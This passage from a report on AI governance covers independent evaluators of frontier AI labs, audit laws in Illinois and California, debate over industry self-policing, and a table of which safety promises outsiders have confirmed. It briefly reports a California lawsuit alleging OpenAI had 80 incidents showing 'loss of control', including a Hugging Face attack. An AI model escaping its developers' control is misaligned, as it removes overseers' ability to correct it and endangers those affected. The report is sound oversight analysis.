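The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator, but it raises a different concern because it has business ties to Anthropic. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's money, but it still has a business relationship to protect. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter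 that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

By early December, none of these evaluators appeared to have published results under the new terms. METR's November reports came from work that had begun before the pledges. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies largely ignore their findings when making decisions.

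### Laws that require audits

Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Until then, a company can withdraw from a voluntary audit or narrow its scope when it expects a bad result. Once audits are compulsory, going without one would break the law, although each audit's value would still depend on what the auditor could see.

California has taken a different approach with a register of AI auditors. A register can help people find auditors, but someone still has to set standards for their work.

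Governments can also investigate through the courts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. But a court can order a company to hand over documents, whereas Transluce has to ask OpenAI for more access and, if OpenAI refuses, can only report the refusal.

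### Should the industry police itself?

Trump's case for self-policing is mainly about competition with China. He argues that America must keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins", and he has praised technology executives for their "tremendous self-policing". He calls the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Its text leaves open the possibility that the measures will become law. Meanwhile, companies can strengthen their safeguards without waiting for Congress or slowing down to satisfy a regulator.

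Anthropic makes a narrower case for outside evaluation. It says it can't publish some information about its models because that information could help attackers or competitors, but an evaluator can see it and tell the public what it means.

Critics compare self-policing to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis, or letting drug companies sell medicines without approval. Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what investigators see, or set different terms for each investigator. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, worries that it isn't clear who will pay the evaluators.

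METR's reviews are the best evidence for the voluntary approach. Without any legal power, METR found an error in one of Anthropic's reports, called its evidence inadequate and later questioned whether the company had crossed a threshold. But Anthropic invited METR in and could have ended the reviews at any time. Critics worry most about companies that wouldn't invite an evaluator, or would do so only on terms that made a damaging finding unlikely. Voluntary reviews can't reveal much about those companies.

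### Which promises have outsiders confirmed?

In this table, "confirmed" means that someone outside the company had enough evidence to establish that the company kept its promise. An outsider's agreement with the company's judgement isn't enough.

| Kind of promise | Confirmed? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework or report | Yes, often | Anyone can check whether the document exists |
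| Letting outsiders test models | Yes, for some models | The American and British institutes and METR have published results |
| Giving an accurate account of an incident | Partly, once | Outside investigators supported the central part of OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack |
| Hosting evaluators with employee-like access | Not yet | METR has still to report on its new access at Anthropic; Transluce says its access at OpenAI falls short |
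| Following internal safety procedures | No | Nobody appears to have published a compliance review |
| Limiting staff access to model weights | No | Nobody appears to have published a check of these limits |
| Acting when a model reaches a threshold | No | METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed a threshold, but the company decides whether it has |
| Keeping catastrophic risk low | No | METR agreed that the risk from some Anthropic models was low, which is an informed opinion rather than a measurement |
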